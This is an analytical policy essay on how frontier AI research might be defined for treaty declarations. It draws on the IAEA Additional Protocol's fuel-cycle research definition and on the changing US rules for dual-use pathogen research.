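# Which Kinds of Frontier AI Research Could Be Defined Tightly Enough for Treaty Declaration

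## Research declarations and how frontier AI models are made

A research declaration is a written report in which a state tells a treaty body what research of a certain kind is under way on its territory, where, and for what purpose. Arms control has relied on such reports for decades. The nearest precedent for AI is the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency under which states report their research on the nuclear fuel cycle. A comparable arrangement for AI would cover research on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

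A declaration requires less than a licensing rule, a ban or an inspection. Suppose a company plans to train an experimental language model on 500 chips for a week. Under a licensing rule, it has to wait for an authority's approval. Under a ban, it cannot run the experiment. In an inspection, outside officials visit the data centre to check what is happening there. Under a declaration rule, the government only includes the experiment, or the programme it belongs to, on a list it sends to the treaty body, and the company carries on with its work.

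In practice a treaty would probably combine some of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported, and divides verification into confirming that the declared uses of computing power are what the state says they are and confirming that there are no undeclared ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly pairs self-reports with physical inspections, and has data centres keep a registry of what their chips do. Both schemes need a settled definition of what a state must report. Without one, an inspector who finds an unlisted experiment can't tell whether the state concealed it or honestly believed it didn't have to be reported.

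The harm done by a badly drawn definition depends on the rule attached to it. Peter Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, groups together proposals for limits on training compute above which a developer would have to report a training run, submit to monitoring, or possibly stop. If the limit is too low, a ban would force a university group to give up a harmless project, while a reporting rule would only require it to fill in a form. Completing the form still takes work, and if it leaks, it shows rivals which ideas a laboratory thinks are worth funding. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could compromise sensitive information and hinder innovation, and a detailed declaration would carry some of the same risk even before any inspection. A declaration can therefore be broader than a ban, but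 there is no benefit in making it vaguer.

### International commitments in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no international instrument requires states to declare AI research. The Paris Call of 9 November, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), is a declaration only in the diplomatic sense of a joint statement, made by nine governments and nine companies. In it, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and the signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents, but no clause requires governments to list the research on their soil. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a voluntary domestic arrangement between President Trump and six AI firms.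 It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation should include common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Perhaps the closest thing to a future recipient of declarations is the institution suggested in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It would be able to set standards and enable verification,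 but the 22 leaders behind the call asked UN members only to explore creating it.

### From small experiments to release

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a computer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one), measures how wrong its predictions are, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times.

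Developers begin work on a new frontier model by training many small ones. Suppose a team thinks a stricter filter on web pages would give better training text. It trains two small models that differ only in the filter and compares them. If the model with the stricter filter does better, the team repeats the test at ten times the size, because many changes that help a small model don't help a large one. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, people in the field often call the experimental runs that prepare for a final run "derisking runs". Developers also do a good deal of other work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic data (training text written by a model), tests of ideas before the company commits to them, and whole models that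 are trained but never released.

These experiments need both people and machines. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it plainly: researchers without computing power cannot find out which of their ideas work, and computing power without researchers has nothing worth running. He borrows a simple model from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, to express this:

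software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems as well as people. If the formula is right, doubling compute while labour stays the same makes progress about 37 per cent faster. The exponents are a modelling choice, and Tadepalli says his main conclusion doesn't depend on this equation. A declaration can use the more modest point that ideas leave few traces a government could count, but testing them uses chips and electricity, and the laboratory's own systems can log that use.

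In the next stage, pretraining, the laboratory runs its chosen recipe at full size, and the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Most of the design choices are fixed before this run begins, but it is still research as well as production, because it is the first real test of whether the forecasts from the small runs hold.

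Post-training covers all the training after that. In fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. Research at this stage, as at the first, consists largely of many short runs with small differences between them, but here they all start from the same pretrained model. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, the o-series, Epoch AI allowed for post-training compute of anywhere between 1 and 30 per cent of the base model's, a range that shows how little outsiders know about this step.

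A model's release doesn't clearly mark the end of its development. The company tests the model for capabilities and dangers, decides who gets access, and then usually keeps training it. Epoch AI estimates that updates to GPT-4o, which added abilities such as generating images and operating a computer, took between 1 and 100 per cent of the original model's compute. Companies can also sell access to models that they never publish.

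### FLOP and the size of a training run

The common unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication or an addition. Some laws already attach duties to a model once its training passes a certain number of FLOP. For an ordinary language model anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting the work per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Learning from the error takes about twice as much, 4 more, because the computer has to work backwards through the network and calculate two things: how the error depends on each layer's inputs, and how it depends on each parameter.

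Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

Denain and Wu show how to convert such a figure into chip-hours and dollars. They assume a chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, pretraining that achieves 15 to 35 per cent of that peak, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. On those assumptions, the example needs about 67,000 to 157,000 chip-hours, or three to seven days on a thousand chips, and costs roughly $100,000 to $470,000. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4o took 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 120 to 600 times as much computation as the example.

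The formula is approximate. It leaves out some of the extra computation that very long texts require, and N should count only the active parameters in models that use only part of their network for each token. It also fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time generating attempts, because generating a token takes only the first 2 operations per parameter.

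Even an exact compute count also can't distinguish an experiment from the training of a product. A start-up could train the 7-billion-parameter model to sell as its main product, while a large laboratory could train exactly the same model to test a data filter and delete it the following week. Both runs would use 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, but only the laboratory's is an experiment. Both also fall well below the scale that Baker and colleagues set for their verification methods, thousands of AI chips in use for several months. They chose that scale partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities, which include much research.

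### How much compute goes to experiments

Final training runs account for less than half of what AI companies spend on computing for research and development. The latest public estimate, which Denain and Wu published in March 2026, covers OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending in stock market filings.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
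|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The pattern holds for companies of very different sizes in two countries, which is decent evidence that it is general, but the exact percentages are less certain. OpenAI's total rests on documents that investors saw in September 2024, with projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess how many years the company had spread one part of the cost over. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The figures also measure dollars rather than FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, between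 jobs or during debugging, so their share of FLOP would be somewhat smaller.

The figures are also ageing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and nobody outside the company can say whether the 2024 proportions still hold after that growth. Anthropic's stock market filing shows that most of its $8.9 billion first-half compute bill went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. This newer disclosure points the same way but doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

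The final training run can shrink while the research behind it grows. GPT-5's final training used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are counted, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A government that reported only the final runs of released models would have recorded a decline in compute.

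The same spending pattern explains why laboratories would resist describing their experiments in detail. Denain and Wu point out that if exploration is the expensive part, a competitor who learns what works could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Their data support this only weakly. MiniMax, which trails the frontier, spends a larger share on final runs, as expected of a company that can skip some of the exploration, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

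Some disclosure of this kind has begun without a treaty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how the company allocates its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to go further by logging every workload in a database, recording its chip-hours, chip type, model and data, and publishing the share of the total that went to research that makes models more capable. They concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to game it, but argue that extra auditing could reduce the error to about 6 per cent.

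Most of that database is easy to fill in. A machine can log chip-hours, and an official with no training in the subject can add them up. Deciding which workloads count as capabilities research is harder, and Dean and Larsen devote a separate supplement to it. A state declaring its AI research to a foreign government would face the same decision. Can any part of this work be defined clearly enough that a ministry official and a researcher would agree on what to report?

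## Nuclear fuel-cycle research under the Additional Protocol

Governments have had to define which nuclear research states should declare since 1997, when the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts the model text, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), signs its own version to supplement an older safeguards agreement, under which it already accounts for its uranium and plutonium. As Baker recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), inspectors working under the older agreements focused on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to find secret ones. After Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments agreed to report much more, including research.

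### The definition

Article 2.a.(i) covers fuel-cycle research, in any country, that uses no nuclear material and that a state funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that someone carries out on its behalf. The state must describe all such research in general terms and give its location. The first report is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and updates are due by 15 May each year. The article omits research that uses nuclear material only because states already report it under the older agreement.

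Article 18.a supplies the definition. Fuel-cycle research means activities "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of one of seven things:

- conversion of nuclear material, which changes its chemical form
- enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235
- fabrication of nuclear fuel
- reactors
- critical facilities, which are experimental assemblies that sustain a chain reaction at very low power
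- reprocessing, which separates plutonium and uranium from used fuel
- processing of intermediate- or high-level waste that contains plutonium, high enriched uranium or uranium-233

The article then excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, as well as research on industrial radioisotopes, on medical, hydrological and agricultural uses, on health and environmental effects, and on improved maintenance. States also need not report work on repackaging waste, or on treating it for storage without separating its elements.

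The word "specifically" narrows the definition a lot. Research on a stronger steel might help someone build a reactor, but it would also help bridge builders, so it is not specifically related to reactors unless the project is about reactors.

The definition also has no minimum size, so one professor's desk study is declarable if it is on a covered subject. The only number Article 18.a relies on is the 20 per cent of uranium-235 at which uranium counts as highly enriched. Other parts of the protocol use many measurements. For example, a state reports the construction of hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material) only if they total at least 6 cubic metres and have shielding equivalent to at least half a metre of concrete. Unlike Article 18.a, most proposals for AI start with an amount of computation and leave the subject of the research vague.

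### Research without nuclear material

Engineers can develop some nuclear equipment to an advanced level before putting any uranium or plutonium into it. The IAEA's standard example is the gas centrifuge. An enrichment centrifuge is a thin-walled cylinder, 75 to 400 millimetres in diameter, that spins in a vacuum with a wall speed of at least 300 metres per second. The hard parts are finding a material that is strong for its weight and machining it precisely enough to keep the cylinder balanced, and engineers can work on both with an empty machine. An inspector who only counts uranium would therefore not detect this work until the state was ready to enrich.

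The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) gives a more general reason, which is that a state acquires nuclear capabilities either through its own research or by importing them. The agency therefore collects reports on both, along with the state's nuclear plans for the next ten years, and looks for inconsistencies. If a state declares work on centrifuge rotors but has no enrichment plant and no plan for one, the IAEA has reason to ask about the work. The small training runs used to decide most of a frontier model's design are comparable to that rotor work.

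The protocol requires less reporting of private research. Under Article 2.b.(i), a state must make "every reasonable effort" to report research it has no part in, but only if the work concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the listed kinds of waste. A private company's research on fuel fabrication can therefore go unreported. The drafters didn't want to demand information that a government might be unable to get, and they kept the three areas closest to separating material that a weapon could use.

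The IAEA counts ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing each as state involvement, so more company research falls under the stronger obligation than the division between public and private suggests. Private companies do most frontier AI work, so a treaty that copied the nuclear articles word for word would put the most important research under the weaker obligation unless the state licensed it.

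### The IAEA's two questions

The first official guidelines for filling in these declarations, from August 1997, did little more than repeat the protocol's language on research. States turned out to need more help, so the IAEA spent almost two years revising the guidelines and published *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). The 2004 guidelines aren't binding, but nearly every state that had submitted declarations by then had followed the 1997 version.

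To separate declarable work from basic research, the IAEA tells an official to ask two questions about a project:

1. If the research succeeds, will it have a direct application?
2. Is that application, at least in part, directly related to developing one of the processes or systems in Article 18.a?

A state declares a research project if the work has a direct application and that application is on the Protocol's list. Suppose a chemist measures how fast certain reactions run, for use in a process for reprocessing spent fuel. The state declares this work because reprocessing is on the list. Another chemist does similar work to recover a radioisotope for hospitals from a target irradiated in a reactor. This also has a direct application, but the state doesn't declare it because medicine is not on the list.

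The guidelines contain enough other examples to show how the IAEA reasons:

| Project | Declare? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study or computer simulation for a listed process | Yes | It helps develop the process, even with no laboratory |
| System to remove heat from a reactor that has lost its coolant | Yes | Safe operation is part of reactor design |
| Device to check the pipes of a reactor's main cooling loop | No | Improved maintenance |
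| Long-term health effects of low radiation doses | No | Health effects |
| Parts made from materials that resist uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment | Yes | The intended end use is nuclear |
| Setting intermediate-level waste in bitumen | No | Nobody separates any elements |

For each project, the state gives a title, a project number, the state's connection to the work, a short description, the objectives and progress, the intended application if it isn't obvious, and any foreign partner. It also gives an address precise enough for an inspector to find the site. When a project stops, the state declares it one last time.

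The IAEA illustrates this with sample entries for an imaginary country called Ruritania. In one, a government laboratory is using private funding to study whether it could adapt the University of Ruritania's laser method for separating stable isotopes to enrich uranium, using two lasers already on the market. The entry gives the project's name, status (just begun) and end date (2003). It contains no laser settings or results, because the agency says it needs only a description at the level of a project or programme. Declarations at this level of detail could partly reassure AI companies worried about their secrets.

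Other Ruritanian entries show that the definition covers very early research. They include an economic study of enrichment costs, a design for an oven that bakes fuel pellets, and a comparison of waste strategies that has so far consisted only of a literature review.

### Uncertain cases

The exclusion of basic research depends on motive. The IAEA exempts basic research that may have an application one day, as long as the current work is neither motivated by an application nor addressed to one. The same measurement can therefore be exempt in one project and declarable in another. In a hypothetical case, a university in Ruritania is writing software to calculate how reactor fuel burns up, and the team discovers that some of the relevant cross-sections (the probabilities that a neutron will react with a given nucleus) aren't known well enough. The sponsors approve a separate study to look for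 better data. Ruritania reports this study because it serves the software project, but would not have to report it if a physicist had investigated the same cross-sections out of curiosity.

In other cases the research has mixed motives. One sample entry covers university work on separating neptunium, americium, curium and plutonium from waste, partly to understand the chemistry and partly to develop new treatment methods. The imaginary official in the IAEA's example declares this work, but a real official could reasonably have left it out as basic research.

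Safety research raises a different difficulty, because Article 18.a excludes research on health effects and maintenance but not on safety, and the three overlap. Research on an emergency cooling system is declarable, while research on a pipe-checking device isn't, even though the device helps prevent the accident the cooling system is meant to handle. This distinction is hard to defend on principle, but a ministry doesn't have to defend it because the IAEA has published which of the two is declarable.

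The agency acknowledges that "judgment will still be required" in cases its published guidance does not answer, and it invites states to consult it. It also advises consultation on safety projects and on the line between state and private research, which it says is sometimes best drawn case by case.

### How the technical lists aged

The protocol has two annexes, one listing manufacturing activities and the other listing equipment and materials whose export a state must report. Both are much more detailed than Article 18.a, but they are outdated. Mayhew (2022), in *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, considered 38 technologies and wrote up 12 gaps as case studies. The annexes were then 25 years old, and their text had not changed.

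The equipment list for reprocessing centres on Purex, a method that dissolves used fuel in nitric acid and extracts the plutonium and uranium with a solvent. Several countries are now developing methods that instead use electrorefiners, which are not on the list. The entry on reactor coolant pumps refers to an American engineering standard that has since changed, so an exporter could report too many pumps or too few. Mayhew adds in a companion paper, *The Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, that nuclear-grade graphite has become so much easier to obtain that reporting it may no longer be useful.

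Vaguer wording does not necessarily help. The section on fuel fabrication refers only to broad kinds of equipment, and Mayhew thinks this could lead states to accidentally leave things out.

Under Article 16.b of the protocol, the IAEA's board can amend the annexes on the advice of an expert group, and amendments take effect for all parties four months later. As of 2022, the board had never set up such a group. A committee on strengthening safeguards discussed an update between 2005 and 2007, among many other proposals, but the committee was widely seen as a political exercise and ended without agreeing on any recommendations.

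Article 18.a has aged better than the export list because it defines research by what a process does, whatever equipment is used. An electrorefiner for used fuel is absent from the list, but research on one still counts as research on reprocessing. However, the article may not cover accelerator-driven systems, in which a particle accelerator supplies neutrons to a core that can't sustain a chain reaction by itself. A state could argue that such a system is neither a reactor nor a critical facility. A Swedish report that Mayhew cites estimated that one could produce three to four kilograms of plutonium a year, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. The quick amendment procedure couldn't be used to add these systems to Article 18.a, because it applies only to the annexes.

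Mayhew studied equipment and manufacturing, so his evidence about research definitions is indirect. It suggests that the more exactly a list describes current hardware, the sooner it will need to be revised, and the revision may never happen.

### Physics and purpose

The nuclear definition works partly because of physics. Uranium is a distinct material, and a centrifuge built to enrich it has few other uses. Richard Hooper, a senior IAEA official during the negotiations, said the manufacturing annex aimed to list every known process for obtaining nuclear material and the signs that each one leaves. That aim is realistic only because there are few known processes. Physics is also why the list in Article 18.a can be short and closed.

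But it doesn't determine which projects belong on the list. The reaction-rate chemistry is similar whether the product is reactor fuel or a medical isotope. The laser method in Ruritania was an ordinary way to separate stable isotopes before someone proposed using it on uranium. In both cases an official has to check the work's purpose, which is usually stated in a grant application or contract.

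The named exclusions then remove whole fields, such as nuclear medicine, that would otherwise overwhelm the declarations. The IAEA can settle doubts and, under Article 2.c, ask a state to clarify an entry. The definition works because it combines all these elements. The question about end use would have nothing to refer to without the closed list, and each ministry would develop its own reading of "basic research" if there were no agency.

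A state can lie more easily when a definition depends on a project's purpose rather than on a physical quantity. It could, for example, describe an enrichment project as work on medical isotopes. But that would be a specific false statement about a named laboratory. The IAEA could compare the statement with import records and ask to visit if they didn't match.

Hooper also distinguished signs that prove a nuclear process is present from signs that only suggest one. Tritium, a form of hydrogen used in advanced weapons, is proof of nuclear material somewhere because in practice it comes from reactors, whereas beryllium is only suggestive. A hall full of AI chips is more like beryllium, since the owner may be training a frontier model or just running existing models for customers.

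### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case, and collected the main criticisms of doing so. The most damaging one for a definition is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses across the economy. The protocol's definition of declarable research depends on end use, and a better training method may have thousands of end uses. Radioisotopes also have many uses, and the protocol excludes them by name, but a batch of medical isotopes is a separate product from reactor fuel, whereas the same AI model can serve both a hospital and an army. An AI definition would probably have to treat the model, or a stage in making it, as the end use, and ignore the eventual customers.

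Critics also object that software is intangible and hard to detect. This is a stronger objection to inspection than to declaration, since the protocol already covers simulations and desk studies that leave hardly any physical trace. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems with inspection would be no larger than those nuclear arms control has managed before. He adds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, which supports starting modestly. However, his case covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, not ideas that a researcher can test on a handful. It also assumes privacy-preserving ways to inspect the chips, which still needed development when he wrote.

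Another common objection is that AI progresses too quickly, and the history of the annexes strengthens it. Leaving a list without updates for 25 years was a nuisance in a slow-moving industry, but an AI list left unrevised would be useless within a few years. Critics also say that there is no agreement about AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. This affects whether states would sign a treaty much more than whether its terms could be clear.

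Hatz replies to the critics that most uses of the nuclear analogy don't require AI and nuclear technology to be alike. People can use it to find concepts, learn what won't work, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This is a fair defence of the literature, but borrowing a treaty clause does require the two cases to be alike in the respects the clause depends on.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is more useful for that purpose. Krawec objects that people reject an "IAEA for AI" in very general terms, and she instead assesses 24 of the agency's tools one at a time. She considers a shared database of public information highly feasible and voluntary reporting by companies moderately feasible. She rates the feasibility of a compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware as low, mainly because no authority exists to demand it. A research definition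 modelled on Article 18.a would face the same problem, since officials would have no such authority to consult.

The Additional Protocol's full obligations fall on states without nuclear weapons, while the recognised nuclear powers choose which measures to accept. Britain's protocol, the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2021), requires the government to report fuel-cycle research only when the work is for, with or otherwise relevant to a state without nuclear weapons. The United States and China lead in AI, so a declaration system that exempted their domestic research would miss most of the work it was meant to cover. An AI treaty would have to require both countries to declare that research, which the Additional Protocol has never done for their domestic nuclear work.

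### Four tests for a definition of AI research

The objections rule out copying the nuclear list, but the nuclear experience still provides four tests that a workable definition has to meet.

Two honest declarants who apply a definition to the same project should reach the same answer. The protocol's wording alone didn't achieve this, so the IAEA had to add its questions and examples. The team that trains two small models to compare filters for web pages is running an experiment with a direct application, so whether it must declare the work depends on the list. If the list contained "pretraining of frontier models", a frontier laboratory would report the experiment, but a search company testing the same filter for its own index would not. If the entry were "advanced AI", two officials could easily disagree about whether either organization had to report it.

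*Coverage* means that the definition includes the work that matters. The centrifuge is the reason for this test, because a rule that applied only once uranium was involved would have missed the years of engineering beforehand. The equivalent mistake for AI would be a rule that covered only the final training run.

The definition should also have little *spillover*, meaning that it covers little ordinary work. The IAEA says it aims to balance useful information against the burden of reporting it, and it does this mainly through the exclusions in Article 18.a. Exclusions can also leave gaps in coverage. Another entry in the export list exempts reactors designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year, apparently to reduce paperwork for exporters of small research reactors. But a reactor that runs on thorium produces uranium-233 instead of plutonium, and uranium-233 could in theory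 also be used to make a bomb, so Mayhew would drop the exemption.

Finally, *durability* means that the definition still works after the technology changes. "Reprocessing of nuclear fuel" still applied after a change of method that made the equipment list outdated. AI methods can change from one model to the next, and the nuclear precedent gives little reason to rely on regular amendments.

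## Pathogen experiments and intrusion software

In biology and computer security, as in AI, people use the same methods for sensitive research and ordinary work. A virologist who wants to know whether bird flu could spread between people may have to alter the virus to find out. A security researcher who wants a company to fix a flaw often has to write a program that exploits it. Governments have tried to define the sensitive part of each field. The United States has rewritten its rules on dangerous pathogen research repeatedly since 2012. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (41 at the time) that coordinate their export controls, adopted a definition of "intrusion software" in 2013 and took four years to correct the rules based on it.

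### Two lists for pathogen research

Arguments about pathogen research usually turn on the phrase "gain of function", meaning experiments that give an organism a new or stronger trait. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) points out that the phrase also covers much research that isn't high risk. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) used a different term, "dual use research of concern". This is, roughly, legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious and widespread harm. Officials could disagree endlessly about what fits that description, so the policy had them apply two narrower conditions first:

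1. The project involves at least one of 15 named agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium.
2. It produces, aims to produce, or can reasonably be expected to produce at least one of seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily, resist treatment or infect new hosts.

Suppose one laboratory sequences Ebola samples from an outbreak, and another breeds a drug-resistant strain of a common gut bacterium. The first project involves a listed agent but no listed effect. The second produces a listed effect, drug resistance, but in a bacterium that isn't listed, so neither project needs further review. If a third laboratory tries to make Ebola resistant to a treatment, its project meets both conditions, and the funding agency has to judge whether the work is of concern.

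The policy also created something close to a declaration system inside one government. Within 60 days, agencies had to tell the White House how many of their projects involved a listed agent and how many of those also had a listed effect. Within 90 days, they had to report how many projects they had judged to be of concern, sorted by agent and type of experiment.

This definition does well on the "same answer" criterion because a laboratory knows whether it has an agent such as Ebola virus. Predicting an experiment's effect is harder, but laboratories only have to do so for 15 agents. That limit also keeps spillover low. The definition's weak point is coverage. ASPR's *Dual Use Research Of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office, describes the scope as a "well-defined subset" and acknowledges that research outside it may also be of concern.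 For example, the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS were not among the 15 agents.

The government dealt with those two separately in October 2014, when it paused funding for experiments expected to make SARS, MERS or influenza viruses more dangerous or transmissible. That rule also combined a short list of agents with an effect, and people still disagreed about what it covered. In 2016 the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation working with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, told the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that it planned to infect humanised mice with hybrid viruses. According to The Intercept (2021), two NIH staff members replied that the experiments appeared to fall under the pause. The organisation had described its plans openly in a progress report, so the dispute was about whether the hybrids would be more dangerous.

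### Wider definitions

A 2017 framework sent the riskiest proposals to a health department panel, which reviewed only four projects, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) then merged the earlier rules and widened them. In May 2025, the White House replaced that policy's definition in an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now applies a slightly reworded version of the order's definition.

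| Rule | Agents | Effects | Remaining judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | 15 named agents and toxins | 7 | Could someone directly misuse the results to cause serious, broad harm? |
| 2024 policy, Category 1 | Federally regulated agents, the most dangerous human pathogens, and most of the next risk group | 9 | Could someone misuse the results with little or no modification? |
| 2024 policy, Category 2 | Any pathogen that could probably cause a pandemic, or that the work may turn into one | 4 | Could the result seriously threaten public health or national security? |
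| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease | 7 | Could there be significant societal consequences? |
| 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | 7 | Could there be significant negative societal consequences? |

Category 2 in the 2024 policy improved coverage by describing what a pathogen can do, so it could include a virus that nobody had yet discovered or made. But researchers had to predict both what they would create and how far it would spread. To help, the drafters explained that an outcome is "reasonably anticipated" if experts think it has a non-trivial likelihood, which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. They also published examples of routine work outside Category 2. One example, which appears in a guidance appendix from Texas Tech University, is developing antivirals against circulating human viruses, provided that nobody expects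 the resistant strains to have enhanced pandemic potential.

Nobody found out how well this would work in practice. Universities had prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the president signed the order the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The order kept the 2012 policy's seven effects almost word for word but dropped the list of agents. The 2026 policy calls this a move from a list-based approach to a risk-based one. That policy's definition of a biological agent includes microbes that harm plants or spoil food, so the agent condition now excludes very little.

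### Forty suspended grants

In June 2025 NIH (2025) told everyone it funded to check their projects against the order's definition by the end of the month. In July it suspended 40 projects. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended projects, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. It also reported that NIH, in a letter to the White House, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

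*The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports complaints that the list included bacterial and fungal projects that posed minimal risk and arguably didn't meet the definition, but almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed gain-of-function research, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and should have been on the list. He accused the officials responsible for virology of deliberately leaving them out.

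NIH staff also disagreed among themselves. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute first identified every project that might fall under the definition, then cut the list to those they judged did. The agency's deputy director overruled them and had them submit the full list.

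The 40 suspensions therefore reflect more than the definition itself. Some projects were wrongly included because the instruction was to include every possible case, and if Ebright is right, some were left out because officials were protecting research they valued. A grant was at stake in every classification, which gave people more reason to misclassify projects than a declaration rule would have.

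The tuberculosis projects are better evidence about wording. The 2024 policy named the tuberculosis bacterium among the pathogens it excluded from Category 1. The order had no list of agents, so it had no place for that exception, and research on drug resistance or on how the bacterium survives in the body can easily resemble one of the seven effects. The order therefore applied to a large field that the earlier drafters had considered and decided to exclude.

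### The pathogen rules in late 2026

The policy of 20 July 2026 bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of the seven effects, if it could also have significant negative consequences for society. Work that "could potentially" have such an effect and such consequences may go ahead only if an independent review body recommends it. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, and research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the agencies' guidance and the review arrangements are in place.

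A researcher now has to distinguish a substantial risk from a potential one, and can lose up to five years of federal funding for getting it wrong. Under a footnote, researchers must also weigh possible medical benefits against the social harm, which makes the task harder. Two honest scientists could agree on everything an experiment will do and still classify it differently because one expects more from the resulting vaccine. The 2012 wording excluded experiments that disrupt immunity if they had a clinical or agricultural justification, but the new wording on immunity has no such exception.

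Supporters of stricter rules share some of these worries. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for tighter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, as the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked the health department to develop standard terms for identifying such research. The department had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

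To help apply its vague definition, the new policy requires researchers to state in writing whether their proposal meets it, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Over time those audits could produce a set of precedents like the IAEA's worked examples. The policy also exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design a new agent, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A plan to build that agent can still trigger review. The nuclear rules, by contrast, make simulations declarable.

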